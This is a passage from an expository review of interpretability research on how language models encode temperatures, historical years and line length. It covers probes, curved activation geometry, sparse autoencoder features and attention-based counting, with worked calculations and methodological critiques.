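|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | icy water | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 15 °C | (2, 1, 0, 0) | cool water | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| 55 °C | (3, 2, 0, 0) | hot water | (0, 0, 3, 2) |
| 100 °C | (3, 3, 0, 0) | boiling water | (0, 0, 3, 3) |

Four temperatures give six moves. The move from 1 to 15 °C is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the move from 55 to 100 °C is (0, 1, 0, 0). These are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The moves from 1 to 100 °C and from 15 to 55 °C are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which point the same way, so their distance is 0. The water moves follow the same pattern in the last two coordinates. Each of the 15 distances between moves is therefore the same in both domains, and the Spearman correlation is 1. Yet every water move is at right angles to its Celsius counterpart, because the two domains use different coordinates.

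If we swap the labels "cool water" and "boiling water", the correlation falls only to 0.63. Two moves that start or end at the same point both contain that point's vector, which tends to make them similar in both domains even when the labels are wrong. The correlation averaged over all 24 ways of matching the four expressions to the four temperatures is 0.37, so we have to compare a real result with the results for shuffled labels, not with zero.

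Four temperatures are also too few for a convincing test. The curve in this example is symmetrical, so the completely reversed matching also scores 1. Two of the 24 matchings therefore reach the top score, and a random matching has an 8% chance of doing so. Cowley and colleagues used 18 expressions partly to avoid this problem.

### The same arrangement in different directions

They arranged the expressions on three scales and assigned a temperature to each by hand. "Steam" appears on two of the scales.

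| Scale | Expressions and assigned temperatures in °C, warmest first |
|---|---|
| Phases | steam 105, puddle 12, fog 10, dew 10, slush 1, ice −10 |
| Precipitation | steam 105, rain 10, sleet 0, frost −3, snow −5, hail −5 |
| Adjectives (with "water") | boiling 100, hot 55, warm 35, room-temperature 21, cool 15, cold 8, icy 1 |

Moves within each scale, always from colder to warmer, give 49 moves and 1,176 distances. The results for layer 10 are as follows.

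| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the water distances | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average correlation with shuffled labels | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mean cosine between a water move and its counterpart | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean cosine among the temperature moves | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Among the water moves, the mean cosine was 0.16. At most one in a thousand shuffles matched the real correlation.

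A water move and its counterpart in the other domain are about 85 degrees apart on average, and two moves from the same domain are typically 76 to 81 degrees apart. If the model had a single direction for "warmer", these angles would be close to 0. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the domains share an arrangement but not a direction for "warmer", and that neither domain has a dominant one of its own. They suspect this is because the curves bend.

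Bending is probably only part of the explanation. The curve in the example above turns through a right angle, yet its moves still have a mean cosine of 0.74. The real moves must also contain much besides temperature. Going from snow to steam changes more than the temperature, and going from 15 to 55 °C changes a digit, which models seem to encode separately from the size of the number.

The domains also had few sparse autoencoder features in common. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 most active features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between water and Celsius features averaged 0.016 for matching pairs, hardly more than the 0.012 for pairs that didn't match.

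The low cosines between individual moves make the domains look more separate than they may be, however. When each move consists mostly of other differences, two moves can be almost perpendicular even if the average directions of their domains are not. One can estimate the angle between these averages from the reported figures. If n moves of length 1 have a mean cosine of c, their average has the length

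√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

which is also the mean cosine between the moves and their average direction. With 49 moves, this is 0.51 for Celsius, 0.43 for Fahrenheit and 0.42 for water. Dividing 0.07 by 0.51 × 0.42 gives a cosine of about 0.33 between the average Celsius direction and the average water direction. For Fahrenheit, the result is about 0.45.

These estimates assume that a water move is as similar to the other temperature moves as it is to its own counterpart. If it is less similar to the other moves, the true values are lower. Still, the results are evidence against a single dominant direction for "warmer", though the two domains could share a weaker one.

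### What a correlation of 0.62 leaves unexplained

A Spearman correlation of 0.62 means the distances in one domain account for about 38% of the variation in the ranks of the distances in the other. The average correlation for shuffled labels corresponds to about 10%. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, the two domains agree on which of two distances is larger about 72% of the time, compared with 60% for shuffled labels and 50% for random guessing.

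Cowley and colleagues also compared the vectors instead of the moves, which avoids the problem of shared endpoints. At layer 10, the correlation was 0.33 for Celsius and 0.48 for Fahrenheit, against a baseline of zero. These results are again clearly better than chance, but they explain only 11% and 23% of the variation in ranks. Cowley and colleagues point out that a vector contains everything about a concept, while a move between two concepts cancels what they share.

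Model size is less of a concern, because the agreement between moves was also higher than with shuffled labels in two much larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B, at all nine depths tested and on both scales. But these tests used the same texts and assigned temperatures, so they can't show whether those choices influenced the result.

Some of the assigned temperatures are debatable. Fog, for example, is listed at 10 °C but can form well below freezing or on a mild evening. Poor choices would probably weaken the agreement rather than create it, but they make it hard to say how close the two arrangements are. With a vector for every degree, it would be easy to repeat the analysis with fog at 2 or 15 °C.

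The scales for phases and precipitation also have a large gap, because steam is at 105 °C and every other expression on them lies between −10 and 12 °C. Of the 49 moves, 16 end at steam or boiling water. A rough division into cold, mild and very hot might therefore produce much of the agreement, even if the model didn't distinguish sleet from rain by temperature. Repeating the test without steam and boiling water would show how well the model orders expressions that are closer in temperature.

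It is unclear whether the numerical vectors represent temperatures or just numbers. The similar results for Celsius and Fahrenheit don't show which, because converting one scale into the other preserves the order of the values and the relative sizes of the gaps. Any curve that runs smoothly from small numbers to large ones might match the water words about as well. The agreement is already 0.56 for Celsius and 0.60 for Fahrenheit at the shallowest layer tested, where the model has had few layers in which to combine a number with its unit. Most of the numerical vectors also did poorly at making the model mention the intended temperature when added to its activations, although leaving out the weakest vectors didn't change the main result.

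One control would be to build vectors for prices or distances with the same numbers and compare them with the water words. If "10 dollars" and "105 dollars" matched fog and steam as well as 10 and 105 °C do, the match between temperatures and water words would show only that the model puts both in order. Since the water texts contained no numbers, that would still mean the model arranges snow, rain and steam partly by how warm they are.

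Cowley and colleagues compared each scale only with the water words, but they could also use the vectors they already have to compare Celsius with Fahrenheit. If a model represents both on a common scale of temperature, its vector for 20 °C should be closer to the one for 68 °F than to the one for 20 °F.

Research on other units gives some reason to doubt that there is a common scale. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. When Qwen3 4B compared metric lengths that were close together, which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in preference, while the lengths converted to a common scale explained about 4%. With easier comparisons included,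 the figures were 82% and 69%, because both approaches usually favour the same answer when the comparison is easy.

Sasaki and colleagues tested lengths and masses but not temperatures. Converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit is harder in one respect, because the scales have different zero points as well as different unit sizes. A model that gave too much weight to the number would wrongly rank 80 °F as hotter than 30 °C, which is 86 °F.

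### A probe for degrees

A linear probe could read degrees even without a dominant direction. It needs only a weighted sum that rises in step with the temperature, and it can ignore everything else that changes from one temperature to the next. The Celsius moves have a mean cosine of 0.51 with their average direction, so they share a component that a probe can use. The probe could also combine other directions to correct for bends in the curve.

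Neither Bhalla et al. nor Cowley et al. report a held-out score for such a probe. As with age, we would learn little from a perfect fit to the training sentences. Cacioli's linear probe, for example, reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer when fitted to activations for 26 numbers.

It is less clear whether a probe trained on degrees would also work on water words. It would fail in the four-temperature example, because the last two coordinates are always zero for the Celsius vectors. A ridge probe therefore gives those coordinates no weight and predicts the same temperature for icy and boiling water. A probe trained on both domains could succeed, but only by adding two unrelated directions, much as a probe for latitude might combine separate directions for cities and lakes.

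In Gemma, transfer would probably be poor, with a low R² and a modest Spearman correlation. Under the same assumption as before, the water moves have a mean cosine of about 0.14 with the average Celsius direction, compared with 0.51 for the Celsius moves. A probe that used this direction would register a water move at roughly a quarter of the size of a Celsius move of the same length. Differences between snow and rain unrelated to temperature would add further errors. This is only a rough guide, because a ridge probe may choose a different direction.

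Even if the probe failed, the shared arrangement might make it possible to convert one domain to the other. Hu and colleagues tested this on the numbers 1 to 9 by shifting, rotating and rescaling the arrangement from one task to fit that from another. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. The fit for temperature would presumably be looser, given the correlation of 0.62. A fair test would again fit the conversion on some of the 18 water expressions and try it on the rest.

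A failed transfer would therefore be hard to interpret, just as it would be if an age probe failed on prices. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* similarly suggests that its probe may have done worse on scientific papers because numbers with different roles in a text occupy different subspaces. A successful transfer would be easier to interpret. If a probe trained only on thermometer readings put snow, rain and steam in the right order, it couldn't be relying on numerals, because the texts about water don't contain any.

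## Historical years: a bending curve and its origin in word statistics

A prompt can give a language model a date as a numeral, as in "the year 1776", or imply one through a name such as "Cleopatra". The first large study of dates used names and headlines. Later studies have mostly used written years, and they explain the curve that years form in the activations better than anyone has yet explained the curves for age or temperature.

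### Dates recalled from names

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tested the Llama 2 models on three kinds of text: the names of the best-known people who died in each decade (up to 350 per decade), the titles of popular songs, films and books with their creators' names, and *New York Times* headlines. They kept all of a creator's works together in either the training or the test data, because a probe trained on some of a singer's songs could otherwise date the rest from the singer's name. The table gives R² on held-out examples for linear probes at 60% of each model's depth.

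| Texts | Date to predict | Number | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | release, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | publication, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

An error of one year lowers R² far more in a set that covers a decade than in one that covers three millennia, so the low scores for headlines don't mean that the probe misses by more years.

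The probes worked well on periods missing from their training data. For the 70B model, the proximity errors (0 at best, 0.5 for random guesses) were as follows.

| Texts | What they withheld | Error with it in the training data | Error with it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | one century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | one decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | one year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

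If the works were spread evenly over the 70 years, an error of 0.105 would mean missing the release date by a little under four years, and 0.122 by a little over four. A probe that had only learned a separate feature for each decade would place works from a withheld decade at the average date, with an error of about 0.375. The increase is also much smaller than for withheld countries, where the error more than doubled. But the test is easier for dates, because a withheld decade usually has a neighbour on each side, and a probe that uses features with blurred boundaries can estimate the missing dates from those neighbours.

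The probe had more trouble when a whole type of text was withheld. When it was trained without one type of work, such as films or books, its average error for works rose from 0.159 to 0.271. For headlines the error rose from 0.144 to 0.219, and for historical figures it stayed at 0.149. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the Spearman correlation for works remained high, so the probe still put the withheld works in roughly the right order but shifted the whole group. They attribute the shift to the uneven distribution of songs, films and books over the decades.

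Simple features of the input provide some of the date information without a language model. Garg used these features to set a floor, then calculated how much of the gap between that floor and the ceiling the probes covered. For works, they covered at least 75%. For historical figures, they covered 58% in the 70B model and 46% in the 7B model, and for headlines 54% and 21%. The 7B model's result for headlines is therefore much weaker than its R² of 0.564 suggests.

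*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats several published analyses using static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, instead of a model's activations. The static vectors pass controls that the original studies used to rule out explanations based on words alone. Where language models do better, the paper distinguishes sorting names into the right century from ordering them within a century. Richer associations between words could be enough to sort names by century, so only ordering them within a century requires something like a timeline.

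### From a curve to a helix

Written years make the shape easier to see. Modell and colleagues took the activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and reduced them to three principal components. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along the links, so that the distance followed the curve around its bends. Ordering the years by this distance gave a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the true order, which means that about 98.5% of pairs of years were in the correct order.

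In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues describe the curve for sentences such as "The date is 1776" as a helix, which is still open but coiled. The coils may come from the digits. Llama 3's tokenizer takes at most three digits at a time, so it splits 1735 into "173" and "5". Bhalla and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which here is the final digit. At that position, 1735, 1745 and 1755 all start from the same vector, and attention has to supply the rest of the year. One turn per decade would be a natural result, much like the circle of period 10 in the helix for numbers. We therefore can't infer from the helix how the model arranges time unless we can separate the effect of the year from the effect of its spelling.

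### A probe that chooses what to predict

An ordinary linear probe tests only whether the year itself can be read from the activations. If the years lie on a bent curve, a linear probe can also read other functions of the year, like the function in the three-temperature toy example that is high only for mild weather.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method called the Manifold Probe that looks for all such functions. It first chooses a function f of the year z together with the weights w and constant b that predict it, by making this sum as small as possible:

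Σ (f(zᵢ) − b − w·aᵢ)² + λ‖w‖² + μ∫f″(z)² dz

Here aᵢ is the activation for example i. The first penalty is the one from ridge regression. The second, weighted by μ, discourages sharp bends in f so that it doesn't fit noise in individual years. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data. Without that condition, the best solution would be to set both f and w to zero, which gives zero error but predicts nothing about the year.

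The method then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, a third that is uncorrelated with both, and so on. For fixed penalties, this search has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point.

The weights w say how to read a function, but they don't say how the activation changes when the year changes. They may tilt away from the direction that carries the function in order to avoid interference from other information. In a second stage, the method therefore fits the activations to each function, which gives a direction u for each. The estimated curve is

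φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

For the three temperatures and small penalties, f₁ would rise steadily and f₂ would have a hump in the middle. Adding them along their directions would restore the bent curve.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 works and 17,381 places in the United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, with half the examples for training and half for testing. For works, the most readable function at every layer was almost exactly the release year, so the original probe had already found the best single function. For places, the most readable function scored higher than either latitude or longitude, so the model's main axes for American geography apparently don't run due north or due east.

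The functions are easier to interpret after a rotation that makes each one close to zero over most of its range. After this rotation at layer 16, many of the 32 leading functions for places each picked out a single state. The five leading functions for works picked out decades only roughly. Five functions are too few to give each of seven decades its own detector, and these five had a held-out R² of only 0.34 to 0.44 after rotation.

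Those scores also indicate how faint the bends are. Rotating a set of functions leaves their average R² nearly unchanged, and the average here is 0.39. If the year itself scores about 0.8, as it did with the ordinary probe, the other four functions must average roughly 0.3, perhaps partly because the model represents release dates only approximately. An uncertainty of several years hardly affects a function that rises over seven decades, but it blurs one that rises and falls within two decades.

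One objection to map probes is that they might only add up features for countries or states. A probe could do this in Llama 2, since states can be read from the model's activations. But a smooth sheet that curves through enough dimensions would also let a probe single out Texas, so both accounts predict that states are readable.

The Manifold Probe needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for a large model, so 99 sentences about age would not be enough without first reducing the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the text. But musical genres and first names go in and out of fashion, so a curve fitted to real songs may partly describe genres and names instead of the year.

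### Seasons on a circle

None of this explains why a model would arrange years along a bent curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the bends to how often words occur together. They use the measure M from the section on places, which is 0 for unrelated words. Simple methods for making word vectors try to match M with dot products. Given enough dimensions, and if M has no negative eigenvalues,

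wᵢ·wⱼ = Mᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the vector for word i. The central assumption is that M depends only on the distance between two words in time or space, a property called translation symmetry. March and April would then go together as strongly as August and September.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

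| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 2.1, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The next two patterns, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have eigenvalue 0.9. Plotted against each other, they place the seasons in order, evenly spaced on a ring. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.1. It lifts spring and autumn slightly above summer and winter, which turns the flat ring into a saddle. The months of the year form the same saddle in real word vectors. The table for countries in the section on places has the same three values but produces a tree, because its 0.5s mark pairs on the same continent instead of neighbours on a loop.

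The patterns for the seasons are samples of sine waves, and this holds for any number of evenly spaced words on a loop. Let positions x run from −1 to 1, with the two ends joined, and let C(s) be the value of M for words a distance s apart. Take the pattern cos(kx), where k is a whole number times π so that the wave fits the loop. To apply M to this pattern, we go to the word at x, multiply the pattern's value at every word by the matching entry of M, and add up the results:

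Σ C(|s|) cos(k(x + s))

The sum runs over all steps s from the word at x to a word on the loop, including s = 0. Since cos(k(x + s)) = cos(kx)cos(ks) − sin(kx)sin(ks), each step forward cancels the equal step back in the second term. What remains is

[Σ C(|s|) cos(ks)] × cos(kx)

This is the original pattern multiplied by a number, so cos(kx) is an eigenvector and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. By the same argument, sin(kx) has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, and each pair traces a circle as x varies.

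In Wikipedia, M falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months, so C(s) = e^(−s/σ), where σ is the distance over which it drops to 37%. On a loop, April is also followed by the next January and the one after that, and Karkada and colleagues add up all these intervals. With many words, the sum in brackets then approaches an integral over the whole line,

∫ e^(−|s|/σ) cos(ks) ds = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

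A word's coordinate grows with the square root of the eigenvalue. Apart from a factor that is the same for all waves, the amplitude of the nth pair is therefore

rₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

For σ = 1, or half the loop, the first three amplitudes are

- r₁ = √(2/10.87) = 0.43
- r₂ = √(2/40.48) = 0.22
- r₃ = √(2/89.83) = 0.15

Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the first pair accounts for 59% of the total, the second for 16% and the third for 7%. A plot of the first two components shows a plain circle. The faster waves appear only in later components, as ripples along the circle.

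### Years have two ends

The year 1700 isn't next to 2020, so the steps forward and back no longer cancel near the ends of the range. For an exponential C, Karkada and colleagues convert the eigenvector condition into a differential equation, the one that describes a swinging pendulum or a vibrating string. Its solutions are sine waves again, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The amplitudes follow the same formula with a new value kₙ in place of πn. The odd-numbered components are sines, with tan k = −σk, and the even-numbered ones are cosines shifted to average zero, with

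tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)

For σ = 1, the first four values of k are 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36.

Suppose the range runs from 1700 to 2020, so that x = 0 is 1860. The first component, sin(2.03x), rises for most of the range, peaks in about 1984 and then falls, so 2020 has the same value as 1948. The second is low at both ends and high in the middle. Together they form a horseshoe, and the later components add smaller, faster oscillations. The first three account for 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance, whereas a straight line would have all of it in the first. Statisticians knew about this shape long before language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derives sine and cosine solutions for a similar exponential.

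The bend follows from the distances. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product, which here comes to 2 − 2e^(−s/σ). With σ = 1, the vectors for 1700 and 1860 are 1.12 apart. On a straight line, the vectors for 1700 and 2020 would be twice as far apart, at 2.25, but they are only 1.32 apart. The direction from 1860 to 2020 must therefore differ by 108 degrees from the direction from 1700 to 1860. Texts rarely mention two distant years together, so moving such years even further apart hardly changes M.

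Modell and colleagues had suggested that bends help later layers read more information from a curve. The word-count account doesn't require that the bends be useful, although a model might still learn to use them.

### Adding waves to get a year

A linear probe can recover the year because sine waves can add up to something close to a straight line. For σ = 1 and no noise, the first component alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.953. Its main error is near each end of the range, where the wave turns. Adding the third component raises R² to 0.991, and adding the fifth raises it to 0.997. The second and fourth contribute nothing because they have the same value at equal distances before and after the middle of the range.

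Karkada and colleagues prove a general limit for loops. With m components, the best linear probe leaves a share of the variation unexplained that is at most about

12/(π²(m − 1))

Ten components would leave an error of no more than 13.5%. The error falls more slowly on a loop than in the open case because the coordinate jumps from its highest value to its lowest where the ends meet, and smooth waves reproduce a jump badly. For a surface such as a map, the error falls only with the square root of the number of components. The proof assumes that slower waves always have larger amplitudes, as they do in the exponential case.

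This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's results with probes limited to a few principal components. As the number of components grew, the probes recovered the order of the dates well before their exact values, as one would expect if the first wave supplies most of the order and the later ones correct the spacing. In practice, noise limits how much the small waves can help, because a probe has to magnify them to use them, and this also magnifies the noise in those directions.

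### Testing the waves

Karkada and colleagues calculated M from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and derived word vectors from M. For the years 1700 to 2020, the components closely followed the predicted waves. The curves had visible kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the word statistics for the years around them differ from those for other years.

The researchers tested decoding by fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and predicting the rest, repeating this 100 times. The error on the training years fell with the number of components about as fast as predicted. The error on the other years jumped when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, because the probe could then fit every training year exactly, including the noise. A ridge penalty removed the jump.

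They also found the predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". Gemma's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, and the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were noticeably similar to one another. The theory doesn't predict that similarity, because it treats each year as a single word.

For the 48 contiguous American states, they assumed that M depends only on the distance between the states' centres and computed the components numerically. The leading components varied slowly across the map, in much the same way as those of word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma. They had to leave out Gemma's first component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. They set the two constants in the prediction by eye, but report that the result hardly depends on these values.

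The theory correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size. The matrix for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which the simple version of the theory rules out.

Sine-shaped components are weak evidence for any particular cause, however, because the derivation needs only a similarity that depends on distance. That similarity could come from word counts or from something a model has computed. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, raise a related concern about neuroscience, where PCA can make patterns look simple and so suggest the wrong explanation. A good match in Gemma shows that its activations for nearby years are similar in the expected way, but that similarity may not have come from pairs of words.

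### Months that never meet

A better test is to change the word counts. Karkada and colleagues removed the link between months by setting M to 0 for every pair of months, as if "March" and "April" occurred together no more often than by chance. They describe this as removing the sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the table of counts instead. Removing the sentences would also have removed some of the months' links to other words, all of which remained in the edited table.

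The months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and these links are enough to place both months in the year. The circle came back with only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, but not with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

The result depends on compression. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, and vectors with that many dimensions could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. The vectors in the test had only 1,000 dimensions, so they could keep only the strongest patterns. The seasonal pattern is strong because it affects many words, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely alters it.

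This makes the theory more plausible for dates that texts don't state. Years presumably have equivalents of "ski" and "beach", such as the names of inventions and politicians. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that vectors for dated texts, including speeches, still fall into chronological order after years, events and personal names are masked, although it calls these controls preliminary. But Karkada and colleagues tested the removal on months, using word vectors. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on text with such links removed and checked whether its curve for years still appears.

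### Where the symmetry breaks down

The assumption that only the distance between years matters can't hold over long periods, because people write far more about some centuries than others. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared the vectors for every year from 1525 to 2524 in three text embedding models. The vectors for years in the distant past and the future were crowded together, and those for future years were especially similar to one another. The paper suggests this is because few texts connect them with distinct events. Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures cover an even longer range, so the simple waves are unlikely to describe them well.

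Word vectors also ignore context. "May" is a month and a verb, and its word vector lies off the circle of months. In Gemma, the activation for "May" stays off the circle when the prompt is just that word, but after "The month of the year is" it moves to its place on the circle over successive layers. The theory describes only where this process starts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tries to describe the rest by averaging what attention does over a large body of text. The average correlates strongly with how often words occur together, which may be how these co-occurrence counts continue to influence the geometry in later layers.

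*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof from lines and loops to much more general symmetries, which lead to other shapes. For objects in the night sky, the theory predicts the sphere that researchers had already found in language models.

### One curve, many features

Sparse autoencoders have trouble representing bends and ripples because a feature's strength can't be negative. A single feature can represent a concept that lies along a ray, but a curve that winds through several dimensions needs at least as many features as dimensions. A wave that swings between positive and negative values along a single direction needs two features.

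Bhalla and colleagues use the term "capture" for when a small, fixed group of features, all available for every year, reproduces the whole curve. Training doesn't particularly encourage capture, because it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and the autoencoders in their study had 32,768 or 65,536 features in total. Different features can therefore cover different stretches of the curve, which is called tiling. The curve is called shattered if the features for different stretches hardly overlap, and diluted if many redundant features overlap.

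Years show how this can save features. Suppose an autoencoder has ten features for the last digit and twenty for the decade. For 1987, it activates the feature for years ending in 7 and the one for the 1980s. These 30 features can identify 200 years with only two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their autoencoders had features that activated for every tenth year and others that carried information about the decade.

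The features for the last digit probably have more to do with numerals than with time, because Bhalla and colleagues read the activations at that digit's token. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found a different kind of feature using transcoders, similar networks that imitate a layer's feed-forward part. Some of these features respond most strongly over a span of one or two years, and according to the paper they reflect both the digits and what texts associate with the period.

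Bhalla and colleagues tested how far the autoencoders were from capture by rebuilding each curve or surface one feature at a time, adding the most useful feature at each step. Averaged over all the concepts, accuracy kept improving as the number of features rose well past the number of dimensions the shapes occupy, which is a sign of dilution. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best with about four features active at once and got worse with fewer or more.

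A single feature can therefore be a poor guide to the concept it belongs to. Someone who found the feature for years ending in 7 would have no reason to suspect that it was part of a timeline, and strengthening that feature alone would push the activation off the curve. Features also vary between autoencoders. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders, the features matched poorly on random text but well on texts that varied a single concept, so the curve is much more consistent across autoencoders than its division into features.

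## Line length: a quantity the model has to count

In text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings, a model needs the number of characters since the last line break to predict where each line will end. It can read a stated age in the prompt or recall a city's latitude from training, but it has to compute this number. A person can see that a line is nearly full, whereas a model receives only a list of tokens, without the number of characters in each.

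In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues first published their study of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces the count from the lengths of single tokens to the prediction of a line break, a much fuller account than anyone has given for age, temperature or place.

### Aluminum or tin

One prompt is wrapped at 50 characters and breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, the line would reach 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. To predict both correctly, the model needs the number of characters on the current line, the width of the text and the length of the next word. The prompt doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier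 lines.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features along one curve

Haiku's average activations for each count lie along the bent curve described in the first section. The curve spans six dimensions. It resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

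Despite its R² of 0.985, the linear probe has a typical error of about five characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. Another set of probes, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had the same typical error.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through individual features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its ten million features respond to the position in the line, each over its own range. At the word "called", one feature for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65 are both active, and their relative strength gives a position in between. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features mark positions more finely near the start of a line. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

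Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. This is a case of what Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Crosscoders of three different sizes divided the line into very similar ranges, so the division is probably not an accident of one training run. The division isn't perfectly clean, because three features respond over roughly the same range, one at every width, another mainly in wide text and the third mainly near the edge.

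### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the curve's leading principal components from the activations at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. The small change elsewhere is evidence against general damage to the model's predictions, which removing directions of large variance could cause.

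They then changed the count without removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced each activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. The probability of a line break changed with c, and it was enough to make the change within the six dimensions of the curve.

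### Why a bent curve has more room

If a model represents counts along a straight line, a longer line makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. But it also makes some activations far longer than others, and the model rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, which would undo much of the benefit. The model could instead give each count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve that bends through a few dimensions is a good compromise.

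A small calculation shows how much a bend can help. Suppose that 150 points must all lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 2/149, or 0.013, apart. Now place count n in four dimensions at

(cos t, sin t, cos 4t, sin 4t) / √2, with t = π(n − 1)/149

The first two coordinates go half-way round a circle while the last two go round another circle twice.

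| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Half circle | 2 | 0.021 |
| Winding curve | 4 | 0.061 |

Noise that typically moves a point by 0.06 along its path would cause an error of four or five counts on the straight line, but only one on the winding curve. The curve also keeps distant counts apart. Counts separated by one full turn of the faster circle share their last two coordinates, but the slower circle keeps them a distance of about 1 from each other.

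A linear probe would still recover the count from the winding curve with an R² of 0.99, about the same as for Haiku. It would mostly use the first coordinate, which falls steadily from the first count to the last.

The real curve also shows what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts move apart, their vectors become less similar, then negatively similar, then slightly similar again. The same pattern appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The simulation shows that limited space can produce ripples, but not that it did so in Haiku. The previous section derived similar ripples from word statistics, but that derivation doesn't apply directly here because no word in the text names the count.

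### How attention heads count

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of vectors that it computes from those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to count the characters in a line. Suppose each token since the last line break gets a weight of 0.05, and the line break gets the rest. The line break's vector is zero, and every other token's vector points in the same fixed direction, with a size equal to the token's length in characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the output along that direction is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65. This head would work for lines of up to 20 tokens, and its outputs would lie on a straight line.

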